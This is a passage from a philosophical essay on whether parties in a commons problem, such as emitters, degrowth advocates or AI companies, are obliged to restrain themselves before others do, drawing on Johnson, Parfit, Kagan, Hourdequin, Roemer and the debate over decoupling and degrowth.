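A refusal to go first can be consistent and still be wrong, but the philosopher Baylor Johnson argued that in many cases it is not wrong. In *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003), he asks whether someone who understands global warming may drive a large car. He thinks most people would answer that everyone should cut their use of a shared resource to a level that would be sustainable if all did the same, whatever others do. He rejects that answer, using Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture.

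If there are 100 animals on the pasture, a herder who adds one gets the whole benefit of it and bears about a hundredth of the damage. A herder who removes one bears the whole loss and gets about a hundredth of the benefit, and a neighbour can put another animal in its place. Johnson's argument runs as follows:

1. No single herder uses enough of the pasture to harm it. Only the total does harm.
2. The only reason for a herder to cut back is therefore to prevent that total harm.
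3. A herder who cuts back alone cannot reasonably expect to prevent it, because the others have the same reasons to carry on.
4. Nobody has a duty to make a sacrifice that cannot achieve its purpose.

The herders do have a duty to work for a collective agreement, by which Johnson mostly means laws and treaties. Once it exists, they must comply even if this requires sacrifice and even if they suspect that a few others are cheating. He says that herders who break a working agreement are free riding, but that those who don't restrain themselves before one exists are not.

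He tests the argument against a hard case in which people are throwing pebbles onto a pile that will eventually crush an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and no one person can stop the killing by holding back. If the herder is allowed to keep her animals, why aren't these people allowed to throw their pebbles?

Johnson's answer depends partly on how much people must sacrifice to hold back. If they would sacrifice almost nothing, they should hold back, and he says the same about a commons. If a dictator will punish anyone who refuses to take part, Johnson is inclined to partly excuse those who comply. But he puts most weight on the agreement people already have, in their shared morality, not to contribute to the death of innocents. They have no such agreement about emissions or grazing.

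That last step is the weakest part of the argument. If shared morality already forbids contributing to the death of innocent people, and emissions contribute to such deaths, then the existing agreement seems to cover emissions. Johnson can reply that most people do not yet see emissions that way, but whether an act is wrong should not depend so heavily on how many people recognize that it is.

Premise 1 also limits the argument to small users, as Johnson says. The argument clearly applies to a single driver, but it may not apply to a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions, or to an AI company whose next model could be dangerous even if every rival stopped.

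People can also leave the work of organising an agreement to others. Johnson accepts this but thinks the problem is milder, because nobody can take the benefits of a campaign the way a neighbour can take the grass a herder leaves. Organisers can also explain, persuade and bargain, whereas a herder who only removes an animal communicates very little.

His reply works better for large parties than for small ones. In the ten-party example, the rule is worth 20 units to each party, so a campaign that uses 1 unit is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the rule by more than 5 percentage points. A government might manage that, but a single voter among millions will not. If individual restraint is pointless because it makes no visible difference, individual campaigning looks pointless for the same reason. Johnson would have to say that contributing to a joint effort counts even when one's own part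 is tiny. He says this about voting, but then a critic can ask why cutting emissions does not count too. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin has replied that integrity requires both campaigning and cutting one's own emissions.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he examined moral principles that might forbid a person to drive a petrol-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun, and found no defensible principle that did. Against the principle that people must not cause harm, he argued that a single drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming. He allowed that not driving might be morally better, and that people might be right to condemn wasteful driving in general. But he thought that the obligation lay with governments, and that individuals should press them to meet it, even while enjoying drives they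 hoped to see made illegal.

The two arguments share the idea that nobody has to make a futile sacrifice. Mark Budolfson, a philosopher who argues against Sinnott-Armstrong's treatment of climate change, also defends that idea, so one can accept it without accepting the rest of *It's Not My Fault*.

Johnson does not say that cutting back alone is useless. It may encourage people to persevere with slower political work, and people who have lived without a car may know best where a town needs buses. Many people also think it hypocritical to propose a sacrifice one has not made, so an organiser may have to make it to convince them. Going first can therefore be good tactics even for someone who has no duty to do it.

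### A fair share when others do less

In the ten-party example, one party's restraint creates 30 units of benefit whether or not anyone joins it. A party that refuses therefore cannot argue that acting alone is futile, and has to argue instead that going first would be unfair.

Liam Murphy worked out a principle of fairness for such cases in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). His subject was beneficence, the duty to help others, and he argued that people who do their part need not make up for those who do not. If ten rich people could end a famine by giving £1,000 each and nine refuse, Murphy's principle does not require the tenth to give £10,000.

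But the tenth still owes £1,000. The principle limits, but does not cancel, what people owe when others fail to contribute. It therefore gives less support than it first appears to for doing nothing until others are bound.

Whether this view excuses a party in the example depends on how one measures a fair share. If the share is what the party gives up, it is 10 units however many others join, so the party owes those 10 units even if it acts alone. If the share is the party's final outcome, it is 20 under joint restraint, and going first would leave the party far below that, at −7.

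The second measure makes more sense when the parties restrain themselves for each other's benefit, because each does so in return for the others' restraint, while the first makes more sense when restraint protects outsiders. A rich country whose emissions mainly harm people in poor countries is not owed anything in return for not harming them. The view that restraint is owed only when others are bound too is therefore more convincing for companies that endanger one another than for companies that endanger the public.

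### When everyone never will

If universal agreement never comes, a party that promises restraint only when everyone else does the same will never have to give anything up. It can repeat the promise for decades and still get credit for good intentions.

Opponents of restraint can also promise to join if everybody else does. The party that gains only half a unit from each restraint would lose 5 units if all ten restrained themselves. If the promise earns it goodwill worth 0.1 units, it comes out ahead as long as the chance of everybody joining is below 2%. An insincere promise is therefore safer when its condition is harder to meet.

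Sincere parties can get stuck as well. If all ten want the rule but nobody drafts it or calls a vote, they will stay at 0, even though each truthfully says it would prefer 20. A legislature can break the deadlock within a country, but there may be nobody responsible for doing so between countries. Conditional promises can help if their makers design them to take effect together, but vague ones cannot.

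A party that holds this view therefore has to show that it wants others to be bound too, and it should do more than speak in favor of the rule that would bind them. Johnson, borrowing a term from Kant, calls this an imperfect duty, meaning that no one can say exactly how much time and effort it requires. Those with more influence owe more. If a large company could noticeably improve a rule's chances of passing but spends nothing on it, its claim that the rule would be worth a great deal to it is hard to believe.

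A party that holds this view should also accept checks on its own conduct, if possible before the rule takes effect. It usually gives up much less by accepting inspection than by restraining itself, so the fear of ending at −7 is a poor excuse for refusing inspection. A party has much more reason to resist inspectors if it hopes to get 27 by cheating than if it is content with 20.

The party should say who must join, what they must give up, by when, and who will verify it. Often it doesn't need everyone to join. Schelling defined the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does, which in the ten-party example is a group of four. A party that insists on all ten may have a point about fairness, since outsiders would do better than members, but it can't claim to be avoiding a loss.

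Schelling also asked whether outsiders would form a second group once the first had committed itself, and in his example they would. With four parties restraining themselves, the other six have 12 units each. If four of those six formed a group, they would have 14 each. The last two would then have 24 each and would drop to 20 if they joined too, so they would stay out unless the others penalised them or threatened to disband. These two would be free riders in the full sense, and they could not use this view as an excuse.

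How many parties must join depends on the problem. In one of Schelling's examples, shipowners can build a lighthouse if enough of them share its cost, no matter how many others use the light for free. Whalers gain nothing by holding back if enough others hunt without limit. Slowing AI resembles the whaling case if a single unrestrained developer could create the danger alone, and the lighthouse case if each developer that slows down makes everyone somewhat safer.

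Finally, the party must not obstruct the rule. Johnson does not expect companies to adopt expensive environmental measures that put them at a disadvantage, but says that those who actively oppose agreements to level the playing field deserve condemnation. Such a party also cannot appeal to the proof of consistency, because it chooses 0 over 20 when it uses its influence to defeat the rule. It may still oppose a particular bill that exempts its rivals or has no means of catching cheats, but it should say which bill it would accept.

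## The view that one should hold back even if others do not

A party that waits for a binding rule keeps its own 10 units, but the other nine go without the 27 units that its restraint would have brought them. Some people think it should hold back even without such a rule. They may believe that restraint does more good than harm even when only one party practises it, that integrity requires it, that a party should choose as if it were choosing for everyone like it, or that holding back is in its own interest. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

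### More good than harm

In the ten-party example, an impartial agent, one that gives everybody's gains and losses the same weight, would hold back even if no others did, because it would give up 10 units to create 30. But impartiality is demanding, because the same arithmetic applies to the next 10 units and the 10 after that.

The calculation depends on the others carrying on exactly as before, but they may do more, as a herder's neighbours can add animals when she takes one off the pasture. Johnson included this possibility in a version of his pebble case, in which a dictator pays a reward for every pebble thrown onto the pile. Less scrupulous villagers pick up the pebbles that others have dropped and throw them too, so one tireless villager could kill the victim alone.

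Leakage is the share of one party's restraint that others undo by expanding in response. If L stands for that share, one party's restraint produces 30(1 − L) units instead of 30, and the party still gives up 10. The group gains only if

30(1 − L) > 10,

so leakage must be below two thirds. In general, with b as the benefit to each party, c as the cost and N as the number of parties, L must be below 1 − c/(Nb).

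| Leakage | Benefit to all ten | Result for the party that restrains | Total for the other nine | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | −7 | 27 | 20 |
| One third | 20 | −8 | 18 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 10 | −9 | 9 | 0 |
| Nine tenths | 3 | −9.7 | 2.7 | −7 |

The limit of two thirds does not count what other parties gain when they expand. If they value what the first party gave up as much as it did, they gain 10L and the total for the group is 20(1 − L), which is positive whenever L is below one. People who buy something only because it has become cheaper usually value it less than the first party did, so the true limit lies between two thirds and one.

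Leakage can also exceed 100%, if those who expand do more damage than the party that held back would have done. An AI company that expects a less careful rival to take its place is claiming that leakage would exceed 100%. If the claim is true, an impartial company should carry on, but AI companies have an obvious interest in believing it.

An impartial agent also has to compare restraint with other uses of the same 10 units. The rule binding all ten parties is worth 200 units to the group, so spending the 10 units on a campaign for the rule would do more good than restraint if it raised the chance of the rule's adoption by more than 15 percentage points. An agent who has the resources for both should do both.

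### Effects too small to notice

With ten thousand parties instead of ten, each receives 0.003 units from one party's restraint, which nobody would notice. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that such effects still count. He imagined many wounded, thirsty men in a desert and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water. If they pour their pints into a cart, the water will be shared equally among the men, and each pint will give each man perhaps one extra drop. No man would notice the drop, but anyone who keeps a pint back deprives the men as a group of a whole pint. In the same way, 0.003 units for each of ten thousand parties still add up to 30.

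Parfit also thought that people go wrong by ignoring small chances of large effects. Shelly Kagan developed this point in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and the order causes a farm to raise 25 more chickens:

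1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

The expected effect, which is the size of an effect multiplied by its probability, is therefore the same as if the farm raised one chicken for each customer. Kagan believed this reasoning covers every case in which many acts together do harm. He argued that if a series of acts makes things worse, at least one act in the series must make them worse.

Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask what follows if no individual contribution is either necessary or sufficient for climate harm. Kagan's example suggests that this may not matter much, since a customer's purchase has an expected effect of one chicken even though it is very probably unnecessary for the next order.

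The philosopher Avram Hiller answered Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about the Sunday drive by appealing to the drive's expected effects. Using John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the suffering or death of one or two people, Hiller concluded that the expected harm of a Sunday drive is comparable to ruining someone's afternoon. Nolt's figure depends on a very uncertain count of future victims, but the harm of a drive would be trivial only if that figure were far too high.

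Mark Budolfson objects that an individual's expected effect can be much smaller than the average effect. Suppose a supermarket chain sells about a million chickens a month and reduces its order only if sales fall below 950,000. If sales hardly ever stray more than 10,000 from a million, a customer who stops buying has practically no chance of changing the order. Together, the customers cause farms to raise a million chickens, or one each on average, but one customer's expected effect is close to zero. Real supply chains contain many such buffers, including spare stock, waste and managers who ignore small fluctuations.

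This objection is stronger for buying chickens than for burning petrol. When a driver burns a litre of petrol, the carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere whatever any manager decides, and every tonne adds slightly to warming. Taking a seat on a flight that would have left anyway is more like buying a chicken.

In a reply to Kagan published the same year as his article, Julia Nefsky doubted that there has to be a trigger. Parfit had described a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases a victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. After a thousand presses the victim is in agony. Kagan thought that at some press the victim must be able to report feeling worse. Nefsky answered that the pain might get worse over the whole series without getting worse at any single press, much as a man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. If she is right, there is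 no harmful press that an individual torturer has a small chance of making, so Kagan's multiplication does not apply.

In a 2021 chapter on climate change, Nefsky added a dilemma. If the expected harm of a drive is negligible, nobody has a duty to skip a drive. If it is large enough to outweigh the pleasure of driving, almost every optional drive is wrong. Most people who think they should drive less hold a view in between, that they must cut back but may choose when.

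In a 2017 article, Nefsky proposes that an act can help to prevent a harm without making a difference to it. The act helps only if the outcome is still open and might be bad partly because too few people act that way. Someone who holds back while enough others may still join is helping in this sense. Holding back does not help if it is already certain that nearly everyone will carry on, so the proposal does not support holding back regardless of what others do.

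These doubts about small effects do not excuse large countries or leading AI companies. For them, the main question is how much of their restraint others would offset by doing more.

### Integrity

The proof that a party can consistently vote for the rule and refuse to go first applies to a party that cares only about its own result, but many advocates claim to care about the harm itself. In a 2010 article, Marion Hourdequin argued that people lack integrity if they campaign for lower emissions but do nothing about their own. By integrity she meant having commitments that fit together across private and public life. Someone who calls climate change a grave wrong at a public meeting but ignores it when booking a holiday keeps that commitment in only part of their life.

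Johnson had already suggested in 2003 that this kind of view might reflect a religious belief that one's chief concern is one's own soul, whatever the practical consequences. He also warned that cutting back can be wrong if it severely deprives innocent dependants or replaces organising.

Johnson's reply to Hourdequin in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011) was more conciliatory. He accepted that individuals have an obligation to reduce their own emissions, but only by a limited amount, and in the service of their main obligation to organise and support collective schemes. He still denied that they must cut all the way to a sustainable level. If someone emits 15 tonnes a year and the sustainable level is 2, Johnson would not require the full cut of 13 tonnes. A cut of 3 might be enough if it convinced the neighbours that the person was serious about an agreement.

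Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, replied that personal emissions cuts do more to spur wider change than Johnson allowed. They communicate something to others and can make the collective problem easier to solve. Such problems are much harder to solve when people behave as traditional game theory prescribes than when they are inclined to cooperate and trust others to reciprocate. She concluded that society needs moral norms of restraint and that we should follow them ourselves.

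By this point the two agreed that individuals should cut their emissions somewhat, and disagreed mainly about whether other people respond. But communication and integrity can call for different cuts. If cuts matter because they communicate, a person should cycle to work where colleagues can see it, and need not worry much about the thermostat at home. If they matter for integrity, the thermostat counts too. Integrity could also justify holding back for ever among people who will never respond, whereas communication could not, because it requires an audience that might eventually respond.

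The appeal to integrity is limited because it applies only to people who already have the commitment. Someone indifferent to the climate can fly every week without any loss of integrity. Critics can therefore use the appeal to say "you first" to advocates, who cannot use it to persuade people who are indifferent.

It is also unclear why campaigning does not satisfy the commitment. Someone who votes for higher taxes to fund better schools does not lack integrity because they never donate to a school. Hourdequin's case is stronger because a person who condemns emissions and keeps emitting is doing what they condemn, whereas the voter did not cause the schools' problems.

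But contributing to a harm need not create a duty to stop alone. In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn agrees with Johnson that people must work for a collective agreement, and adds that those who would otherwise contribute to the harm have further, negative duties. They must take reasonable precautions, which on her account means trying to establish a collective solution. A large emitter therefore has a stronger duty than a bystander to seek one, even if neither has to cut emissions before others do.

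### Choosing for everyone like you

In a 1983 column in Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they cannot communicate and will never meet again. He reasoned that two equally rational players facing the same choice will reach the same answer. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and each prefers mutual cooperation. He called this reasoning superrationality.

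Hofstadter tried it out on twenty friends and acquaintances. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

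Superrationality does not require perfect copies. Suppose one of the ten parties thinks that, if it restrains itself, each of the other nine is more likely to do so by some amount d, because they reason in similar ways. Its expected gain from restraint is then

3 − 10 + 27d = 27d − 7.

The party gains 20 if the others are perfect copies (d = 1) and loses 7 if their choices are unrelated to its own (d = 0). It breaks even when d is 7/27, or about 26 percentage points, which is a lot to infer about a rival company or a foreign government from one's own decision.

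Even a strong correlation does not satisfy most critics, because the party's choice is only evidence of what the others do and does not cause it. If the other nine had already put their decisions in sealed envelopes, the party would be 7 units better off not restraining itself, whatever the envelopes contained. Hofstadter's defenders can answer that groups who think as he does end up richer than groups who think as his critics do. Both claims are true, and decision theorists still disagree about which should guide the choice.

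The reasoning also depends on the parties being alike. The party that gains only half a unit from each restraint would do worse if everyone held back, so superrationality gives it no reason to hold back. A company with a large lead in AI and one struggling to catch up may also make different choices based on the same argument.

Most importantly, the correlation disappears once a party knows what the others have done. If it has watched them carry on for years, its own restraint is no longer evidence that they will stop. Superrationality therefore supports holding back without an agreement only if others may be doing the same.

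The economist John Roemer described such cooperation without relying on correlation. In game theory's standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own action. In Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium, which he set out at length in *How We Cooperate* (2019), each player takes the action they would most like everyone to take. In the ten-party example, nobody holds back in the Nash equilibrium and everyone ends at 0, while in the Kantian equilibrium everyone holds back and ends at 20.

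When parties differ in size or in what they want, they may not agree on one action for all. Roemer then asks whether any of them would prefer that everyone raise or cut their contributions by the same proportion. If none would, he calls the contributions a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. He proved that if each party always benefits when others contribute more, and everyone contributes something, the result is efficient, meaning that no other set of contributions would make one party better off without making another worse off.

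Suppose each of the ten parties can choose how much to restrain itself. If a party chooses an amount x, every party gains 3x units, but the party itself loses 15x², so each further increase in restraint takes more from it than the last. In the Nash equilibrium each party chooses 0.1 and gains 2.85 units overall, whereas in the Kantian equilibrium each chooses 1 and gains 15. But if a single Kantian chooses 1 while the other nine parties choose 0.1, the Kantian loses 9.3 units overall and each of the others gains 5.55. Roemer recognises that Kantian cooperation depends on trust that others will reason in the same way.

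It also depends on how people measure what they do. Suppose two countries would each emit 100 units without restraint, and one has cut its emissions by 10 and the other by 1. If both increase their cuts by a tenth, the first cuts another 1 unit and the second another 0.1. If both instead reduce their remaining emissions by 1%, they cut another 0.9 and 0.99 units. "What if we all did a little more?" can therefore mean at least two things, and each country can pick the meaning that suits it. Economists are still working on this kind of problem. RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Game Theory* (2026) lists a paper by Igor Sloev and Gerasimos Lianos on strategy rescaling and the stability of Kantian optimization.

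In *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher examines how individuals reason about collective-action problems and considers "we-reasoning", in which people start from what they could do together and work out their own part. Passengers who can lift a fallen tree off the road together would naturally reason this way, but if the others have already driven away, the one who stays has no part of the joint task left to do.

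### Restraint as self-protection

Samuel Alexander, the director of the Simplicity Institute, offers a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on others at all. In his 2026 article for the Real-World Economics Review, Alexander describes the obstacles to degrowth at three levels:

- **Households:** if one household consumes less while its neighbours consume more, its sacrifice may not matter.
- **Firms:** a business that aims only for enough may not survive against competitors that maximise profit.
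- **States:** a state that embraces degrowth while its rivals pursue growth, military strength and new technology may simply be surrendering power to them.

At every level, growth can look rational to whoever is choosing, even though the combined ecological damage eventually destabilises everyone. Alexander answers that degrowth-like practices have a "second order" rationality. Pursuing growth may be a good strategy within the present economy, but if growth is undermining that economy, preparing for a breakdown is also sensible. He recommends working for coordinated degrowth where possible and building resilience in case it never comes, and he thinks the two efforts overlap considerably. He does not claim that holding back alone guarantees success.

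In the ten-party example, a party that restrains itself alone loses 7 units, so the protection it gains must be worth more than 7 units to justify restraint. If the chance of a breakdown is 10%, restraint must save the party more than 70 units in a breakdown. If it does, the party should restrain itself whatever the others do, and it is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

That would make "you first" a stronger reply to the advocate, because someone who says the benefits of restraint outweigh the sacrifice cannot argue that going first is too great a sacrifice.

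The argument is most convincing for households. A family with low expenses, no debt and a vegetable garden can cope better than most with a lost job or a jump in food prices. A firm with few debts may outlast its rivals in a crisis, but only if it survives the competition until then. The argument is least convincing for states, since a hostile neighbour could exploit a state's weakness long before any ecological breakdown. Wealth also provides protection by paying for sea walls, hospitals and imported food.

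The argument hardly applies to AI. A family that grows its own food depends less on the supermarket, but a company that slows down is as exposed as everyone else to a dangerous system built by a rival.

A worsening environment will not necessarily make restraint more attractive either. Alexander cites Carrozzo Magli and Manfredi (2022), *Coordination games vs prisoner's dilemma in sustainability games*, when he says that degrowth's dilemma is more than a simple prisoner's dilemma. But they find that short-term interests usually do produce a prisoner's dilemma, and that parties can coordinate only through long-term interaction, possibly under the pressure of environmental decline. They also prove that this decline can hinder cooperation in some circumstances, and they name poverty and inequality as the first of the forces that push parties towards damaging behaviour.

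Alexander has another reason to start with households. In an earlier article, Alexander and Gleeson (2021) called hopes of a government leading degrowth from the top down "slim-to-non-existent". They expected no politics beyond growth until a broad culture of sufficiency created demand for it. On this view, frugal households help to build that culture, but this reason concerns their influence on others rather than their own safety.

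Blake Alcott doubted that such households reduce environmental damage even a little. *The sufficiency strategy* (Alcott, 2008) examines whether frugality in rich countries would lower humanity's total impact. When frugal people buy less fuel, its price falls slightly, and people who could not afford as much before buy more. Alcott argued that in the short run these extra purchases can cancel out the entire reduction. *Limits of energy sufficiency* (Sorrell, 2020) adds that people with lower fuel bills spend the savings on other goods or invest them, which causes further emissions.

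Johnson wrote in 2003 that when one person cuts carbon dioxide emissions, nobody else has an incentive to emit more, whereas herders have an incentive to use the grass a neighbour leaves. He was right about the atmosphere but overlooked the fuel market, where one person's restraint leaves more fuel for others to use.

The size of this effect depends on how buyers and producers respond to the price. Suppose that when the price falls by 1%, other buyers use d% more and producers supply s% less. Leakage through the price is then

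L = d / (d + s).

If d is 0.3 and s is 0.6, others undo a third of the restraint. If producers sell the same amount at any price, s is 0 and others undo all of it, as Alcott feared. Restraint by one of the ten parties stops benefiting the group when leakage passes two thirds, which happens when d is more than twice s.

The people who buy the cheaper fuel may be much poorer than the person who gave it up. An impartial agent could welcome that as a transfer from rich to poor, although it does nothing for the climate.

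Alcott's argument does not affect Alexander's claim about resilience, since the frugal family is just as well prepared for a crisis even if strangers burn every litre it saves. But the family cannot then claim to have reduced the damage. A legal limit on total fuel use would prevent lower prices from raising the total. If people could trade their allowances under that limit, though, someone who used less than their share would only leave more for others, and holding back alone would achieve even less than it would without the limit.

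## The view that restraint would be a mistake even if everyone joined

People who argue for going first, for waiting for a binding rule or for holding back regardless mostly assume that joint restraint would be good, as does anyone who calls growth or AI development a prisoner's dilemma. Many opponents disagree. In the ten-party example, where each party loses 10 units by restraining itself, joint restraint leaves everyone better off only if each party's restraint brings every party more than 1 unit. Opponents think the benefit is smaller than that, or that a party loses well over 10 units, or that whoever enforces the rule will do more damage than the rule prevents.

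The "you first" objection is irrelevant to these opponents, because they do not want anyone to make the sacrifice, and an advocate's sincerity does not make the plan any better.

### What countries buy with growth

The usual case for growth is that countries pay for schools, hospitals and research out of their income, and can afford more of them as it rises. Poor countries have the most to gain. If everyone had an equal share of the world's current income, each person would get between $10,000 and $15,000 a year, which is below the official poverty line for an American living alone. The same income buys more in poor countries, so it would mean less hardship there than in America, but redistribution alone could not give everyone what people in rich countries have now.

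Advocates of degrowth can accept this, since they want only rich countries to shrink. Terzi doubts that poorer countries would do well as a result. Degrowth would have rich countries send them more resources while cutting their own output, and he argues that countries become less generous when they have less. The think tank RethinkX, in its advocacy piece *Is degrowth a solution to the climate crisis?* (2026), blames the crisis on how people produce things rather than how much they consume. It argues that cleaner methods are already replacing dirty ones and that a shrinking economy would stifle the innovation behind them.

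Economists have modelled a related argument about safety, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises several of their papers. Hall and Jones pointed out that as people get richer, each further purchase adds less to their lives but another year of life stays valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on health. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this to catastrophes. He suggested that humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could improve its chances of survival by shortening the dangerous period. But Charles Jones argued that the same preference for safety can make it best for a society to restrain its growth. The argument for growth is therefore strongest where people are poor, which is roughly where advocates of degrowth would allow it.

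### Whether emissions can fall while output rises

Growth need not raise emissions. If a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of its output, grows at a rate g, and emissions per unit of output fall at a rate d, then each year total emissions change by a factor of

(1 + g)(1 − d).

If output grows by 2%, total emissions rise by about 1% when emissions per unit of output fall by 1%, and drop by about 3% when emissions per unit fall by 5%. Economists call a fall in emissions per unit of output "decoupling", and they call it "absolute" when total emissions fall while output grows.

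Estimates of how many countries have decoupled economic growth from emissions vary widely. *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions* found decoupling in 49 of 164 countries, with 42% of GDP and 20% of the population. It counted countries where carbon dioxide per person and GDP per person had recently moved in opposite directions. That pattern would also fit a country whose emissions rose while incomes fell, and the 49 include North Korea and Burundi, so it is poor evidence of a green economy. A British think tank estimated that 92% of the world economy has decoupled. Parrique (2026), in *A response to Jonathan Aldred*, objects that the think tank considered only emissions per unit of output, not how much countries still emit or what their climate targets require.

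Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, measured the speed of decoupling in 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019. They counted the emissions behind everything a country consumes, including imports, so moving factories abroad would not improve its record. Eleven of the 36 cut emissions, by an average of 1.6% a year, while their GDP grew. At those rates, they would need an average of 223 years to cut their emissions by 95%.

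Vogel and Hickel then took the carbon the world can still emit while keeping a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and divided it between countries by population. To stay within their shares, the eleven countries would have needed to be cutting emissions by 30% a year by 2025. The UK came closest, but it had managed only 3.1% a year and needed 16%.

These figures are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that growth at recent rates is compatible with the 1.5°C target, and nearly as serious a problem for degrowth. With continued growth, the UK's emissions per unit of output would have had to fall by 17.4% a year, compared with the 5.3% it had achieved. Ending growth would have lowered the requirement only to 16%. If emissions per unit of output had kept falling by 5.3%, GDP would have had to shrink by about 11% a year, slightly more than it did in 2020, during the pandemic. Vogel and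 Hickel recommend combining lower demand with faster technological change, but unless the country accepted a collapse in output, most of the cut in emissions would have to come from technology.

Parrique and a co-author made a similar calculation for the European Union's less demanding goal of a 55% cut in emissions by 2030. To meet it while growing by 2% a year, the EU would have to improve its carbon efficiency two to four times faster than before. If efficiency improved no faster than before, GDP would have to shrink by 2% a year. The required speed depends on the target, so much of the disagreement over whether decoupling is fast enough is about how much rich countries may still emit. That depends on what they owe to poorer countries and how much warming people are willing to risk.

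Success stories also depend on the choice of years and measures. The Guardian celebrated Romania, whose emissions fell by 75% between 1990 and 2023. Parrique answers that most of the cuts came during recessions, especially after the fall of communism, and that emissions per person, counting imports, rose from 3.6 tonnes in 1999 to 4.1 in 2023. He is less fair to Ireland, which he dismisses because its emissions were roughly the same in 2023 as in 1995. They rose until the 2008 financial crisis and have declined since, which a comparison starting in 1995 hides.

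### Does a cleaner economy have to be smaller?

Jonathan Aldred, a Cambridge economist, wants policies that reduce consumption but doubts that GDP has to fall. In the passages that Parrique quotes from his 2026 article *Degrowth as climate policy*, Aldred argues that the physical scale of an economy is separate from the money value of its output. If people buy fewer flights and more health care, GDP may rise or fall. He also thinks falling GDP could slow the move to clean energy, because companies and governments would have less to invest. He sees no obvious reason why 10% decoupling with zero growth would be less realistic than 4% decoupling with a 6% contraction.

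Parrique replies with an imaginary economy that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and must get down to 20 million within ten years, a cut of 15% a year. Its emissions per unit of output have been falling by 2.2% a year. To reach the target while growing by 1% a year, it would have to reduce them about seven times as fast. If they keep falling at the current rate, the economy has to shrink by nearly 13% a year. He thinks faster decoupling is socially acceptable but may not be technically possible, while shrinking is technically straightforward but socially unacceptable. A government that closes domestic air routes reduces emissions the same day, and it can reopen the routes if cleaner planes arrive.

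But after ten years of this, the imaginary economy would be a quarter of its original size. Paying pensions and debts and running hospitals on a quarter of the income would be harder than "technically straightforward" suggests.

Parrique expects greener habits to reduce GDP because they tend to be cheaper. An iPhone has a two-year warranty, while a Fairphone, a more durable rival, has a five-year one. If owners replaced their phones only when the warranty ran out, switching to Fairphones would mean buying 60% fewer phones, and each would cost €552 instead of €1,329. Each owner's yearly spending on phones would fall from about €665 to €110. But total spending falls only if people also earn less or save more. Someone who works as much as before will probably spend the €555 saved on something else, perhaps a flight. Parrique's conclusion therefore depends on people working shorter hours, as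 he hopes they will.

Parrique replies to Aldred's worry about investment that labour and materials matter more than money. A motorway and a cycle path need the same materials, so a country that builds fewer motorways can build more cycle paths. But idle road builders do not start building cycle paths unless someone hires them, and in an ordinary recession companies may cancel clean projects along with dirty ones. Parrique insists elsewhere that planned degrowth differs from a recession as a diet differs from an amputation. This is true only if a government chooses which industries shrink and finds the workers something else to do.

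In the most frugal scenario simulated by ADEME, the French environmental agency, French GDP shrinks for almost a decade and then grows again, ending up 5.7% below the business-as-usual forecast for 2050. If that is right, critics who speak of impoverishment are exaggerating. But the economy in this scenario grows for most of the period, so it has hardly given up growth.

### How good the research on degrowth is

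In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 academic publications with "degrowth" or "postgrowth" in the title. Only 17 used a mathematical model, while 31 analysed quantitative data and 23 qualitative data. Savin and van den Bergh classed the rest, almost 90% of the total, as opinion. Many of the case studies covered small or unusual places, such as an ecovillage in Missouri with about 30 residents. One treated Cuba's economic crisis of the 1990s as an experiment in degrowth, although nobody had planned it as one.

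In *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, Parrique (2024) objects to choosing studies by title. He quotes Julia Steinberger, who led a degrowth project that published 33 papers, roughly half of them data analysis and modelling. Only two of the 33 would have qualified for the review. This is a good reason to distrust the 90% figure, because technical papers may well not mention degrowth in their titles.

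Critics complain that few studies estimate what degrowth would do to a whole economy. One study of Canada concluded that substantial emissions cuts would involve GDP falling by about half. Another study found that degrowth could reduce inequality but would increase the public deficit. These findings are reasons for caution, but a handful of models cannot settle whether degrowth would be a mistake if everyone joined.

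Savin and van den Bergh favour some restraint in the form of strict climate policy, such as a cap on total emissions with tradable permits. The cap might make the economy smaller, but they see no need to aim for that. They want governments to harmonise a few effective policies, because countries can free ride on each other's cuts. By contrast, an earlier review that Parrique co-wrote had counted 530 proposals in the degrowth literature. Someone who agrees with Savin and van den Bergh can see a prisoner's dilemma in emissions but not in output, and will think that degrowth restrains the wrong one.

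### The cost of a power that can bind everyone

Someone has to enforce a cap, just as someone has to collect the fine of 8 units in the ten-party example, and the payoffs leave out the harm that enforcement may do. Officials may use their powers against political opponents. Industries may persuade officials to exempt friends and hinder rivals. Suppose joint restraint brings each party 20 units, but the enforcer may become oppressive and take 200 units from each. The rule is then worth having only if the chance of oppression is below 10%.

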